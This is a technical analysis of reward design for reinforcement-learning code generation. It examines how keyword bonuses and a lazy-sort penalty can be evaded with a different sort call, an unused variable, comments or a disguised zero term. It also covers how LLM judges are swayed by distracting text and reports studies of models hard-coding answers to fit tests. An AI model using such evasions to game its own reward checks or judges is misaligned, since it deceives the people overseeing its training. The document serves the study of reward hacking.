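The bonus is also 0.2, though it drops to 0.04 later in training. A program earns it by containing any one of 14 words, and further matches add nothing. Three are names of input fields: "interactions", "precedence" and "mutex" (short for mutual exclusion). Eight relate to graphs: "graph", "edge", "vertex", "adjacency", "neighbor", "topological", "dag" (a directed acyclic graph) and "networkx" (a Python library for graphs). The other three, "recursion", "memoization" and "backtrack", are programming techniques. A program that crashes or times out gets an execution reward of zero whatever words it contains.

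Both tests match substrings, so a variable named "unsorted" counts as "sorted", and a comment containing "knowledge" triggers the bonus because it contains "edge". A lazy sort that mentions only the singular "interaction" still gets the penalty. The published rule also doesn't strip out comments, so a lazy sort with the comment "TODO: handle interactions" avoids the penalty and gets the bonus.

### Five programs

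An SDS program reads its input in two parts. The "requirements" hold the limits on the size of the selection and the other constraints, while the "catalog" holds the items, with their weights, and the interactions. This is a complete lazy sort for the four-item instance, where the only constraint is to choose exactly two items:

```python
import json, sys
data = json.load(sys.stdin)
items = data["catalog"]["variables"]
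k = data["requirements"]["cardinality_bounds"][1]
chosen = sorted(range(len(items)), key=lambda i: -items[i]["weight"])[:k]
print(json.dumps({"selection": {"variables": chosen}}))
```

The second program does the same thing with a list's own sort method, replacing the fifth line with these three:

```python
chosen = list(range(len(items)))
chosen.sort(key=lambda i: -items[i]["weight"])
chosen = chosen[:k]
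```

The third is the first program with one extra line, which loads the interactions into a variable that nothing else uses:

```python
pairs = data["catalog"]["interactions"]
```

The fourth is a greedy rule that counts interactions with the items it has already chosen:

```python
pairs = data["catalog"]["interactions"]
chosen = []
def gain(i):
    return items[i]["weight"] + sum(
        pairs.get(f"{min(i, j)},{max(i, j)}", 0) for j in chosen)
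while len(chosen) < k:
    rest = [i for i in range(len(items)) if i not in chosen]
    chosen.append(max(rest, key=gain))
```

The fifth uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random pair, repeatedly swaps one item for another, and calculates each selection's score from the weights and interactions. Its central step decides whether to keep a swap, and the temperature `T` falls as the search goes on:

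```python
delta = score(new) - score(current)
if delta > 0 or random.random() < math.exp(delta / T):
    current = new
```

Applying the rule by hand gives the following results.

| Program | Score | "sorted" | "weight" | "interactions" | Penalty | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lazy sort | −1 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lazy sort with the list method | −1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
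| Lazy sort with unused interactions | −1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Greedy rule | 6 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Simulated annealing | 14 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only the plain lazy sort gets the penalty, although the next two programs print the same selection. The extra line in the third program doesn't change its output, but it turns a deduction of 0.2 into a bonus of 0.2.

### Why good programs pass and lazy sorts escape

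The rule seldom flags a good program, because the interactions are stored under the key "interactions" and a program would normally read them by writing out that key. A programmer could avoid writing the key, for example by looping over everything in the catalogue, but has little reason to.

This exemption matters because good programs also sort. The input labels each pair with the smaller item number first, so a careful program might call `sorted` on two item numbers to look up their interaction. A rule that penalised every program containing "sorted" and "weight" would penalise that one too. Most of the remaining false alarms come from instances with negligible interactions, where a lazy sort is a good program but still loses 0.2.

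The rule misses bad programs because each condition is a weak sign of laziness. Nearly every SDS program contains "weight", which is another input key. A Python program can rank items without "sorted" by using the list method `sort`, the `nlargest` function, NumPy's `argsort` or a loop that repeatedly takes the maximum.

A lazy sort can also mention the interactions by accident. Massoudi and colleagues print one complete solver from their trained policy, and the solver copies each input field, including the interactions, into a separate variable before starting the search. If the policy began a lazy sort with the same lines, the rule would not flag it. Massoudi and colleagues do not report how often the penalty applied during training, so the share of lazy sorts it reached is unknown.

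The bonus is even less selective. A program normally has to read the prerequisites and exclusions to satisfy the constraints, so it contains "precedence" and "mutex". A lazy sort that checks both gets the bonus without using any interactions. If it also calls `sorted` and never refers to interactions, it gets the penalty as well, and early in training the two cancel exactly. The bonus may help at the start, when some programs ignore the constraints. Once every program in a group reads them, they all get the bonus, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average.

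In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which gap a policy finds first when a language model grades its mathematics answers. They multiplied how often the untrained policy produced each type of bad answer by how often the grader accepted it. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step. The policy learned to exploit the grader in 12 of their 36 main runs, and each time it began with the answer type that had the highest exposure. The type with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs.

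For a fixed text rule, the acceptance rate of a given program is either 0 or 1, so exposure depends only on how often the policy already writes it. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their bad answers in the policy's fine-tuning data because the original model hardly ever produced them, but a model that writes Python already uses a list's sort method. Training produced 256 programs per step in both their study and Massoudi and colleagues'. If 1% of Massoudi and colleagues' programs were lazy sorts of this kind, about 2.6 per step would escape the penalty, which is more than 1.92, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

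The comparison is loose because a wrong answer accepted by their grader earned full reward, whereas a lazy sort that the text rule misses only avoids a deduction, and its poor score still lowers its reward.

### Syntax trees and data flow

A stronger check could examine the program's structure rather than its wording. The simplest version parses the program into a syntax tree, which represents its statements and expressions and how they nest. Parsing removes comments, so a note about interactions no longer helps a program pass the check. A rule can then search the tree for any ranking operation whose key is an item's weight, whether the program uses `sorted`, the list method or `nlargest`. That would catch the second program, but the designer still has to list the ways of ranking and might leave out a hand-written loop.

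The third program needs another rule because its tree does refer to the interactions. Code-quality tools can flag a variable that a program assigns but never reads. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward based on one of these tools, Pylint, which gives each program an overall score out of 10 without running it. That score combines unused variables with many unrelated faults, so a rule that checks only for unused variables would suit SDS better. A program could still pass that rule by printing the number of interactions to an error log.

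Other rewards usually use syntax trees to measure how similar a program is to a reference program. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) compares the trees of new code and the model's earlier code, ignoring variable names, to discourage changes in what the code does. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes PPO-Coder, which compares both syntax trees and data-flow graphs with those of a reference solution. On SDS, this approach would mean choosing an approved solver in advance and rewarding the policy for resembling it, so a better solver that worked differently would lose reward.

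A data-flow check can also work without a reference program. The checker starts where the program reads the interactions and follows those values through every calculation to see whether they can affect the printed selection. In the third program they cannot, so the check flags it. In the greedy rule they enter `gain`, which determines the item that `max` returns.

Simulated annealing is a harder case because the selection consists of randomly chosen item numbers, and no interaction value is ever copied into it. The interactions only affect `delta`, which determines whether the line `current = new` runs. A checker that follows assignments but ignores branches would miss this effect and flag the best of the five programs. The checker must therefore count a value as used when it controls a branch. But this makes evasion easier, since a lazy sort could stop with an error message if the interactions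 were missing, and that test would count as use.

Both versions miss a subtler disguise, in which the program ranks items by weight plus zero times their total interactions. The interaction values enter the ranking formula but don't affect the order. A checker can simplify away a literal zero, but the program could compute the zero indirectly. No published experiment applies these checks to SDS programs, but the definitions of the checks imply the following results.

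| Program | Text rule | Syntax tree | Data flow, including branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lazy sort | flags | flags | flags |
| Lazy sort with the list method | misses | flags | flags |
| Lazy sort with unused interactions | misses | flags only with an unused-variable rule | flags |
| Lazy sort with interactions times a disguised zero | misses | misses | misses |
| Greedy rule | passes | passes | passes |
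| Simulated annealing | passes | passes | passes |

### A language model as judge

A language model could read the whole program and judge directly whether the interactions affect which items it selects. A capable model should recognise all the lazy sorts in the table, including the one with the disguised zero, so the designer wouldn't have to list every form in advance.

Some training systems already use such judges, usually after a check that takes less compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a model examined code that had passed its tests and gave zero reward to anything it classified as a successful hack. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gives half the reward for code that compiles. The other half depends on whether a model judges the repair equivalent in meaning to a reference repair, because commenting out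 the faulty line can be enough to make a program compile.

*FrogNano* (2026) flags suspicious evaluation runs with rules that take little compute, then uses a model to discard the false alarms. The model's instructions state that most of the runs it receives are innocent. This approach needs a broad first stage, but the lazy-sort rule is narrow. A judge placed behind it would receive the first of the five programs but not the next two. To serve as the first stage, the rule would have to pass on every program that ranks items by weight, whether or not the program mentions interactions.

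Judges also make mistakes that a parser would not. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues asked language models whether programs were correct, with and without added text that didn't change what the programs did. GPT-4o rejected 63.1% of incorrect Python programs, but only 51.0% when the words "correct code" appeared at the top. Adding a function that the program never called reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejections from 63.5% to 56.8%, but made GPT-4o reject both correct and incorrect programs more often. A lazy sort that includes an elaborate function for scoring interactions but never calls it contains the same kind of unused code.

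These judges are now old, and deciding whether a program is correct is harder than deciding whether one set of values affects a choice. The more recent *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) still found large effects from presentation when it kept the code fixed and varied the judge's instructions. The largest swing for a GPT-based judge came from distracting text, which cut its accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. On SDS the designer would write the instructions, but the policy would write the program and its comments, which the judge also reads.

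In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well models detect reward hacking in 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained it. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it saw several together. The scores are F1 averages, which fall with both missed hacks and false alarms. Models had more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the code than those visible in its form.

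GRPO samples several programs for each task, so a designer could show the judge more than one at a time. Deshpande and colleagues found that hacks were easier to spot when the group included honest examples. On SDS, the judge would therefore be least reliable when most of the group are lazy sorts, which is when the penalty is most needed.

Any judge would also need testing on a good sample of SDS programs first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on a full set of 54 repositories.

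### Rice's theorem

No static check can be both complete and free of error. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. "Changing the interactions can change the selection" is one of these properties.

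The proof for SDS starts by supposing that a perfect checker exists. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, selects items with the greedy rule above. If P finishes, the selection depends on the interactions. If P runs for ever, the new program never selects anything, so the interactions have no effect. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on the new program to determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

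The theorem allows a checker that is right about most programs, or one that sometimes returns "don't know". It doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, so the lazy-sort rule always gives a definite answer. But a static check on whether a program uses the interactions must miss some lazy sorts, reject some good solvers, or leave some programs undecided. The text rule's errors are mostly missed lazy sorts, which are safer than false alarms for an exploration shortcut.

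A designer can get around the theorem by restricting what the policy may write. For example, the policy could write only a function that proposes changes to a selection, while the harness runs a fixed search and calculates every score, interactions included. This guarantees that the interactions matter, but the designer has then chosen the search method. Because SDS programs have a five-second limit, a designer could in principle test each one on every input up to a given size, but there are far too many inputs. Running a program on a few altered inputs is practical and can prove that the interactions matter, but not that they never do.

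Even a perfect check of whether the interactions affect the selection would not be enough. If a program ranks items by weight plus a billionth of their interactions, the interactions can break a tie and so affect the selection, but the program is still effectively a lazy sort. The greedy rule uses the interactions fully and still scores 6 where 14 is possible, and only that score distinguishes it from a proper search.

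### Whether the check is a "semantic type-check"

Massoudi and colleagues describe the structural reward as a "semantic type-check, not a solution leak". They argue that it discourages the policy from ignoring the interactions, but the policy must still find an algorithm.

The first half of the description is too generous. The lazy-sort rule is closer to a lint rule, an automated warning about common bad habits, than to a type checker. A type checker also works on a program's text, but in a language with a sound type system, passing the check guarantees that certain errors cannot occur, whereas passing the lazy-sort rule guarantees nothing about how the program treats interactions. The rule is not semantic either, since three programs with identical behaviour got three different results.

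The claim about leaks holds up better. The penalty names no algorithm, and the task description already states that interactions count towards the score. It is less clear that the bonus leaks nothing, because "backtrack" and "memoization" are names of techniques, and "neighbor" is the usual word for a nearby solution in simulated annealing. But a program that reads the constraints has already earned the bonus, so it gains nothing more by including these words, and none of the 14 words refers to annealing.

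The prompt gives the policy much stronger hints than the keyword list does. It warns that greedy selection will probably get stuck, tells the policy to check whether its algorithm just picks the next best item, and suggests "lookahead, backtracking, or iterative improvement". It doesn't name simulated annealing, but it describes the kind of search that simulated annealing performs.

With the same prompt, 21.9% of the distinct programs the untrained model wrote already resembled simulated annealing, but 28.8% of those mistakenly compared each new selection with the best one so far instead of the current one. The correction can be to change `best_value` to `current_value` in the line that decides whether to accept a move. Neither name affects the penalty or the bonus, so the structural reward stays the same, and any pressure to fix the mistake had to come from the program's results.

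## The size and timing of structural rewards

The lazy-sort penalty subtracts 0.2 from an execution term with a weight of 0.2, so it lowers the total reward by only 0.04, compared with the 0.94 that a perfect program earns early in training. Massoudi and colleagues nevertheless call the penalty "the decisive factor" in overcoming the habits their model learned in pretraining. They chose the weights so that solution quality would dominate, without searching over alternatives, and they report no run with a larger or smaller penalty. A reduction of 0.04 could be decisive in some cases and make almost no difference in others.

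### The reward for each program

The total reward is

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.20\,E + 0.70\,N,$$

where $F$ is 1 for a correctly formatted answer, $E$ is the execution term and $N$ is the solution score after normalising and gating. Besides the 0.3 for a valid selection, the execution term gives 0.1 to a program that runs without an error and another 0.1 if its output contains a selection. A well-formatted program with a valid selection therefore starts from 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20.

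The table adds the other terms for the five programs from the previous section, on the original four-item instance. It also includes a lazy sort that calls `sorted` and reads the prerequisites and exclusions, which earns it the keyword bonus.

| Program | Base | Bonus | Penalty | Solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lazy sort | 0.20 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lazy sort that reads the constraints | 0.20 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
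| Lazy sort with the list method | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lazy sort with unused interactions | 0.20 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Greedy rule | 0.20 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.20 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The solution score adds 0.20 to the greedy rule's reward, five times the penalty, so the greedy rule would rank above every lazy sort even without structural terms. Clipping raises each lazy sort's solution score from −1 to zero, so only the text rules distinguish among the lazy sorts, and they rank them in an order unrelated to quality.

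The sorter that reads the constraints gets a bonus, which offsets its penalty only when it is compared with programs that lack the bonus. If every program in the group has the bonus, the sorter still scores 0.04 below the others.

The two text rules can outweigh validity. A program that wrongly prints three items breaks one constraint and loses the 0.3 for a valid selection. But if it contains the word "graph", it still gets 0.17 early in training, slightly more than the 0.16 for the plain lazy sort.

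### Why 0.04 can decide an update

Suppose the programs in a group differ only in whether they get the penalty, and half of them do. Their rewards are 0.16 and 0.20, with an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, a penalty ten times as large would give the same advantages. If a share $p$ of the group gets the penalty,

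$$A_{\text{penalised}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

and the size of the penalty appears in neither formula.

The penalty matters much less when the solution scores differ. In a group with two plain lazy sorts, a greedy rule and a simulated annealing program, each lazy sort has an advantage of −0.91 with the penalty and −0.89 without it.

The penalty therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker. That suits an exploration shortcut, since the policy most needs a push when it writes nothing but lazy sorts and the solution score can't tell them apart. But a tie-breaker favours any program that avoids the deduction, whether or not it is a better program. Here are two groups of 64 on the four-item instance:

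| Group | Plain lazy sort | Lazy sort with the list method | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 plain lazy sorts, one with the list method | −0.13 | +7.94 | |
| 62 plain lazy sorts, one with the list method, one annealing program | −0.13 | +0.45 | +7.92 |

In the first group, the program that merely calls a different sorting function gets the largest advantage possible in a group of 64. In the second, a real search gets nearly all the reinforcement, and the disguised lazy sort gets little. Whether the penalty leads to a disguise or a search depends heavily on what the policy writes while the ties last. A disguise is easier to find, because it needs only a small change to a program the policy already writes.

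Ties on the solution score are fairly common on SDS. About 14% of the groups that Massoudi and colleagues reconstructed contained no valid program. In those groups, the lazy-sort penalty equals the largest deduction for broken constraints, so a penalised program that breaks one constraint ranks below an unpenalised one that breaks seven. The text rules have the most influence in groups where the policy still has to learn to produce a valid selection.

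### Instances where sorting is right

If all the interactions in the four-item instance were zero, A and B would be the best selection, with a score of 9. The estimated maximum would also be 9, so both a lazy sort and a successful search would receive the full 0.70 for the solution. The plain lazy sort would receive 0.86 in total, and the annealing program 0.94.

In a group with two of each, the lazy sorts get −1 and the annealing programs get +1. Training therefore pushes the policy away from a correct sort as strongly as from a bad one on a deceptive instance. The final selections don't get worse as long as the search finds A and B, but the search takes longer and can fail. If it timed out, the search would get only the 0.10 for format, a loss of 0.84. Its lead of 0.08 outweighs that risk if it times out on fewer than about 9.5% of such instances, so the reward can favour a search that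 fails one time in eleven over a sort that never fails.

This drawback is probably small on SDS. The greedy rule reads the interactions, so it is not penalised even on the instances designed to suit it. A lazy sort is the right program only where the interactions barely matter, and none of the ten instance types has that as its stated purpose.

A penalty for sorting could do much more harm on another problem. In Alam and Rastogi's activity scheduling task, sorting by finish time is part of an optimal method, so the penalty would be wrong on every instance.

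### When a penalised shortcut still pays

The size a penalty needs depends on how often the check catches the shortcut and how well an honest attempt would do. Let $r_s$ be the shortcut's reward before any penalty, $P$ the penalty and $d$ the share of shortcut programs that the check detects. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and earns $r_h$, or fails and earns $r_f$. The shortcut still has the higher expected reward when

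$$r_s - dP > q\,r_h + (1-q)\,r_f.$$

On the four-item instance, suppose an annealing program earns 0.71 when it finishes and 0.10 when it times out. It must finish about 16% of the time to match a lazy sort that escapes the penalty, and about 10% of the time to match a plain lazy sort, which always gets the penalty. The penalty therefore lets a search earn more reward than a lazy sort while the search is still unreliable, though the difference is modest. To match the greedy rule, the annealing program must finish about 56% of the time, and the lazy-sort penalty can't lower that figure because it doesn't apply to the greedy rule.

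Specification shortcuts need larger penalties. Suppose a hard-coded answer earns 1, an honest success also earns 1 and an honest failure earns nothing. The condition for removing the incentive to hard-code becomes

$$P > \frac{1-q}{d}.$$

| Honest success rate | Detection rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | more than 0.56 |
| 5% | 90% | more than 1.06 |
| 5% | 50% | more than 1.90 |

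Many systems give zero reward to a program they catch using a shortcut, which amounts to a penalty of 1. This deters shortcuts only if the detection rate exceeds the rate at which honest attempts fail. If honest attempts at a task succeed one time in twenty, the check has to catch more than 95% of shortcuts. Hard tasks therefore need the best detectors, and they are also the tasks where shortcuts can increase a policy's reward the most.

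If the check also flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, the denominator becomes $d - f$, so the penalty must be larger. In the last row of the table, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the penalty needed from 1.90 to about 2.4. If the check flags honest attempts as often as shortcuts, no penalty is large enough.

A designer who doesn't know these rates may be tempted to choose a huge penalty. GRPO makes that costly. Take a group with one honest success, two honest failures and one hard-coded program that the check catches:

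| Penalty | Honest success | Each honest failure | Caught shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 10 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −1.72 |

The larger penalty hardly increases the pressure against the shortcut. It mostly narrows the difference between succeeding and failing, and the update starts to reinforce programs only because the check did not flag them.

The formula also assumes a fixed detection rate, but training changes it. The lazy-sort rule always catches `sorted` but never catches the list method. If the policy starts by using each equally often, the average detection rate is 50%, but it falls as the penalty on `sorted` makes the list method more common. For the list method, $d$ is zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. A designer should therefore apply the condition to each form of the shortcut separately and worry most about the one with the lowest detection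 rate.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a well-known way to add guidance in reinforcement learning without changing which policies are best. One of its cautionary examples is a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for each movement towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away.

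Their solution starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising the state $s$ is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. A cyclist who gains potential by moving towards the goal now gives it back by moving away, so circling earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other bonus based on the agent's moves can change them in some environment.

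For a program, the starting state $s_0$ is the task description, and each token leads to a new state until the program is complete at $s_T$. Adding up the discounted bonuses, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In a task that ends, the guarantee requires the final potential to be zero. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the task description. Every program in a GRPO group has the same task description, so subtracting the group average removes the bonus.

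A potential could still help an algorithm that assigns credit to each token. It might give some reward as soon as the program starts to use the interactions and take it back at the end, which would give the policy early positive feedback. GRPO, as Massoudi and colleagues use it, scores only the finished program, so the guarantee does not cover any structural term that gives different rewards to finished programs for the same task. The lazy-sort penalty must do this to have any effect, so the guarantee cannot cover it, whatever its size.

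### Hackability and added terms

Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of hackability, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), compares two rewards over a set of policies. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ for its expected reward in training. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

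$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{train}}(\pi) > J_{\text{train}}(\pi').$$

In other words, a change of policy can raise the training reward while making the true result worse.

The structural terms on SDS create such a pair. Suppose one policy writes a lazy sort when an instance has no interactions and a search otherwise, while another always writes a search, which falls 5% short of the best score on the instances without interactions. The first policy has the higher true score. The second loses 0.035 of solution reward on those instances but gains 0.08 from earning the bonus and avoiding the penalty, so it gets the higher training reward.

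Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. If the policies include every random mixture of behaviours, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A structural term that changes any ranking therefore makes the reward hackable. For a finite list of policies, two different rewards can be unhackable. The result for random mixtures is more relevant to language models because training can continuously adjust the probabilities that make up a model's policy.

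Nearly every useful added term fails this test, so a designer can't use it to decide which terms to avoid. The size of the possible loss is a better guide. Between two valid programs on the same instance, the SDS text rules can shift the total by at most 0.08, so they can reverse a difference in normalised solution score of up to 0.08/0.7, or about 0.11. A bonus of 0.5 in the total reward could reverse a difference of 0.71, which is more than the gap between the lazy sort and the best selection on the four-item instance.

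The limit of 0.11 applies to the reward and can't be used to predict how fast training moves. Because of the tie effect, a term that can reverse only small differences in quality can still control an update when the group has no larger differences.

### Fading the bonus

After 40% of training, Massoudi and colleagues reduce the keyword bonus from 0.04 to 0.008 of the total reward. They intend this to emphasise structured code early in training. The lazy-sort penalty stays at 0.04, five times the reduced bonus.

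| Program | Early total | Total after fading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lazy sort | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Lazy sort that reads the constraints | 0.200 | 0.168 |
| Lazy sort with the list method | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Lazy sort with unused interactions | 0.240 | 0.208 |
| Greedy rule | 0.440 | 0.408 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.707 | 0.675 |

Fading removes most of the protection the bonus gave the sorter that reads the constraints. It also reduces the largest difference in solution score that the text rules can reverse, from about 0.11 to 0.07.

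Ties make fading out the bonus less effective. If half the programs in a group have the bonus and the programs are otherwise equal, their advantages are +1 and −1 both before and after the bonus is reduced. To stop a structural term from influencing tied groups, a designer has to remove it completely or use a version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

The bonus may not have fallen at all during training. Massoudi and colleagues define progress as the current step divided by the total number of steps, but don't specify which total they mean. They ran 90 steps, and if that is the total, the bonus fell at step 36. But they also describe a full pass through the training prompts as about 2,000 steps. If the code used that total, the bonus would have fallen at step 800, long after training stopped.

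Either way, their result isn't evidence for fading, because they don't compare schedules. They also don't test what happens if the penalty disappears once the policy has learned to search.

### Larger and denser credit

Massoudi and colleagues also tried a text-based term with more weight. It penalised programs that shared many four-token sequences with others in their group, to try to keep the policy's programs varied. They gave the term a weight of 0.10 and lowered the solution score's weight by the same amount, to 0.60. The mean pass rate fell from 97.8% to 61.3%, and 36.1% of outputs broke a constraint.

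They explain that few kinds of program work on such a constrained problem, so pressure to be different drives the policy away from the ones that do. This is plausible, because once most of a group consists of good annealing programs, the term penalises programs for resembling successful ones. The comparison changes two weights at once, but moving 0.10 away from the solution score seems unlikely to account for so large a drop unless the new penalty also contributed.

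A reward can also go wrong by giving credit for many small steps. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, introduced Text2Opt-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model reads a description of an optimisation problem and writes code that sets the problem up for Gurobi, a commercial solver. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on resource-allocation problems of 2 to 11 variables. One version of the reward gave 1 for the correct optimal value and 0 for anything else. Another gave partial credit:

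| Achievement | Credit |
|---|---|
| The answer contains code | 0.05 |
| The code runs | 0.10 |
| The solver reports an optimal solution | 0.10 |
| The number of variables matches the reference | 0.05 |
| The solution satisfies the reference constraints | up to 0.20 |
| The objective value is close to the correct one | up to 0.20 |

An exact solution got 1 instead of the sum. On 248 test problems with up to 20 variables, the results were as follows.

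| Training | All problems | Up to 11 variables | 12 to 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 44.0% | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| Partial credit | 30.2% | 56.8% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues state in the main text that the model exploited the intermediate rewards, but in the appendix they say only that partial credit "may encourage" the model to collect it without reaching a correct solution. They do not report examining the programs for this behaviour, and they give one result for each reward, so chance in training may have affected the size of the drop.

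The arithmetic offers an explanation that doesn't need any deliberate-looking exploit. The most common error in their benchmark is to set up the right problem with a wrong number in it. Of the untrained model's failures, 62.8% had the correct number of variables and constraints but the wrong objective value. Suppose such a program satisfies all the constraints and misses the correct value by 1.5%. It earns 0.67 in partial credit. In a group of five, which is the size they used, the two rewards treat it very differently:

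| Program | Number | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1 | +2.00 | +1.32 |
| Near miss | 2 | −0.50 | +0.51 |
| No code | 2 | −0.50 | −1.17 |

Partial credit reinforces near misses, although they contain the error that is most important to remove in training. As intended, it also trains the model on groups without any exact solution, where the all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. On harder problems, however, this can teach the model to write programs that run but are only nearly right.

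This experiment is better evidence about dense credit than about structural checks, because most of the credit depends on what happens when the code runs. Only the credit for the variable count depends on how the program sets up the problem. Gao and colleagues leave such counts out of their evaluation because correct formulations can have different counts.

### Credit for each attempt

Dense credit can come from scoring every attempt in a series, as well as from breaking one program into parts. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program, sees the result of one failing public test and tries again. Chen and colleagues collected series of up to three attempts in advance, cut them into pieces and trained the model to write only the next program. The reward was the share of hidden tests that this program passed. Standard training would instead generate the whole series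 before each update.

A half-correct program can therefore earn half the reward. To keep full success achievable, they used only series in which at least one program passed every hidden test. They also removed problems that the model always solved on the first attempt. After training, the Qwen3 8B model solved 38.5% of problems on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, up from 32.3%, and a second 8-billion-parameter model rose from 22.7% to 31.7%. These gains show that a model can improve a good deal with partial credit, but not that partial credit was harmless, because they didn't train a version with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

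As a side effect, the training made Qwen3 8B change its programs to fit wrong test feedback more often. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that the feedback was sometimes wrong, and used GPT-5 to classify cases where a model changed its program to fit. For Qwen3 8B, these cases rose from 229 before training to 855 after fine-tuning and COBALT, and those that involved hard-coded answers rose from 73 to 435.

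They added examples with misleading feedback to the training data and kept scoring programs by the hidden tests, without adding a penalty for hard-coding. The total fell to 85 and the hard-coded cases to 15. Presumably, once the data included these examples, the model learned from the outcome reward that following a public test doesn't always raise its score. The model's LiveCodeBench score fell slightly, perhaps because it had become less likely to act on correct feedback.

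### Format, static checks and similarity to a reference

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards, each used alone, for training two diffusion language models. These models write a program by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of from left to right. One reward was based on running tests. The other four were based on whether the answer contained code, whether the code parsed, how well it scored on the code-quality tool Pylint, and how closely it resembled a reference solution. The similarity score combined token overlap and syntax-tree overlap. A problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed.

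| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 14.9% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
| Contains code | 65.2% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 8.1% |
| Parses | 52.0% | 7.3% | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| Pylint | 67.1% | 15.5% | 70.9% | 4.0% |
| Similarity | 65.7% | 13.8% | 70.3% | 7.5% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that Pylint is the most reliable of the rewards that don't run the code. Pylint's advantage is clear for DiffuCoder on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but Dream-Coder did about twice as well on LiveCodeBench with the reward for merely containing code as with Pylint.

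During DiffuCoder's training, the structural reward soon came close to its maximum, while the test reward stayed near zero. Once every program in a group contains code, GRPO cancels the credit, so the structural reward can hardly be teaching the model to program. A model trained with this reward may have stayed close to its starting point. If so, its 11-point lead on HumanEval over the model trained with the test reward would mean that the test reward made the model worse. The comparison doesn't include either model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether this happened.

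A simple structural reward is fairly harmless later in training, once nearly all outputs earn it. Similarity to a reference solution doesn't saturate so easily. A trivial program can earn credit for containing code or parsing, but it can't closely resemble a full solution, and two serious attempts will usually get different scores. Similarity therefore gives more information about a program than the early steps in Text2Opt-Bench's partial credit.

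The weakness of rewarding similarity to a reference solution is that code can resemble the reference without solving the problem. Ouyang and colleagues found that similarity worked best when they trained on easy problems, where it gave the highest HumanEval score of any single reward, at 63.2%. When they trained on hard problems, Pylint did better. This is probably because a model that is already close to the right answer can reach it by matching the reference more closely, while a model that is far from it can copy the structure of a solution without its logic. Easy problems may also have fewer good solutions that look different from the reference.

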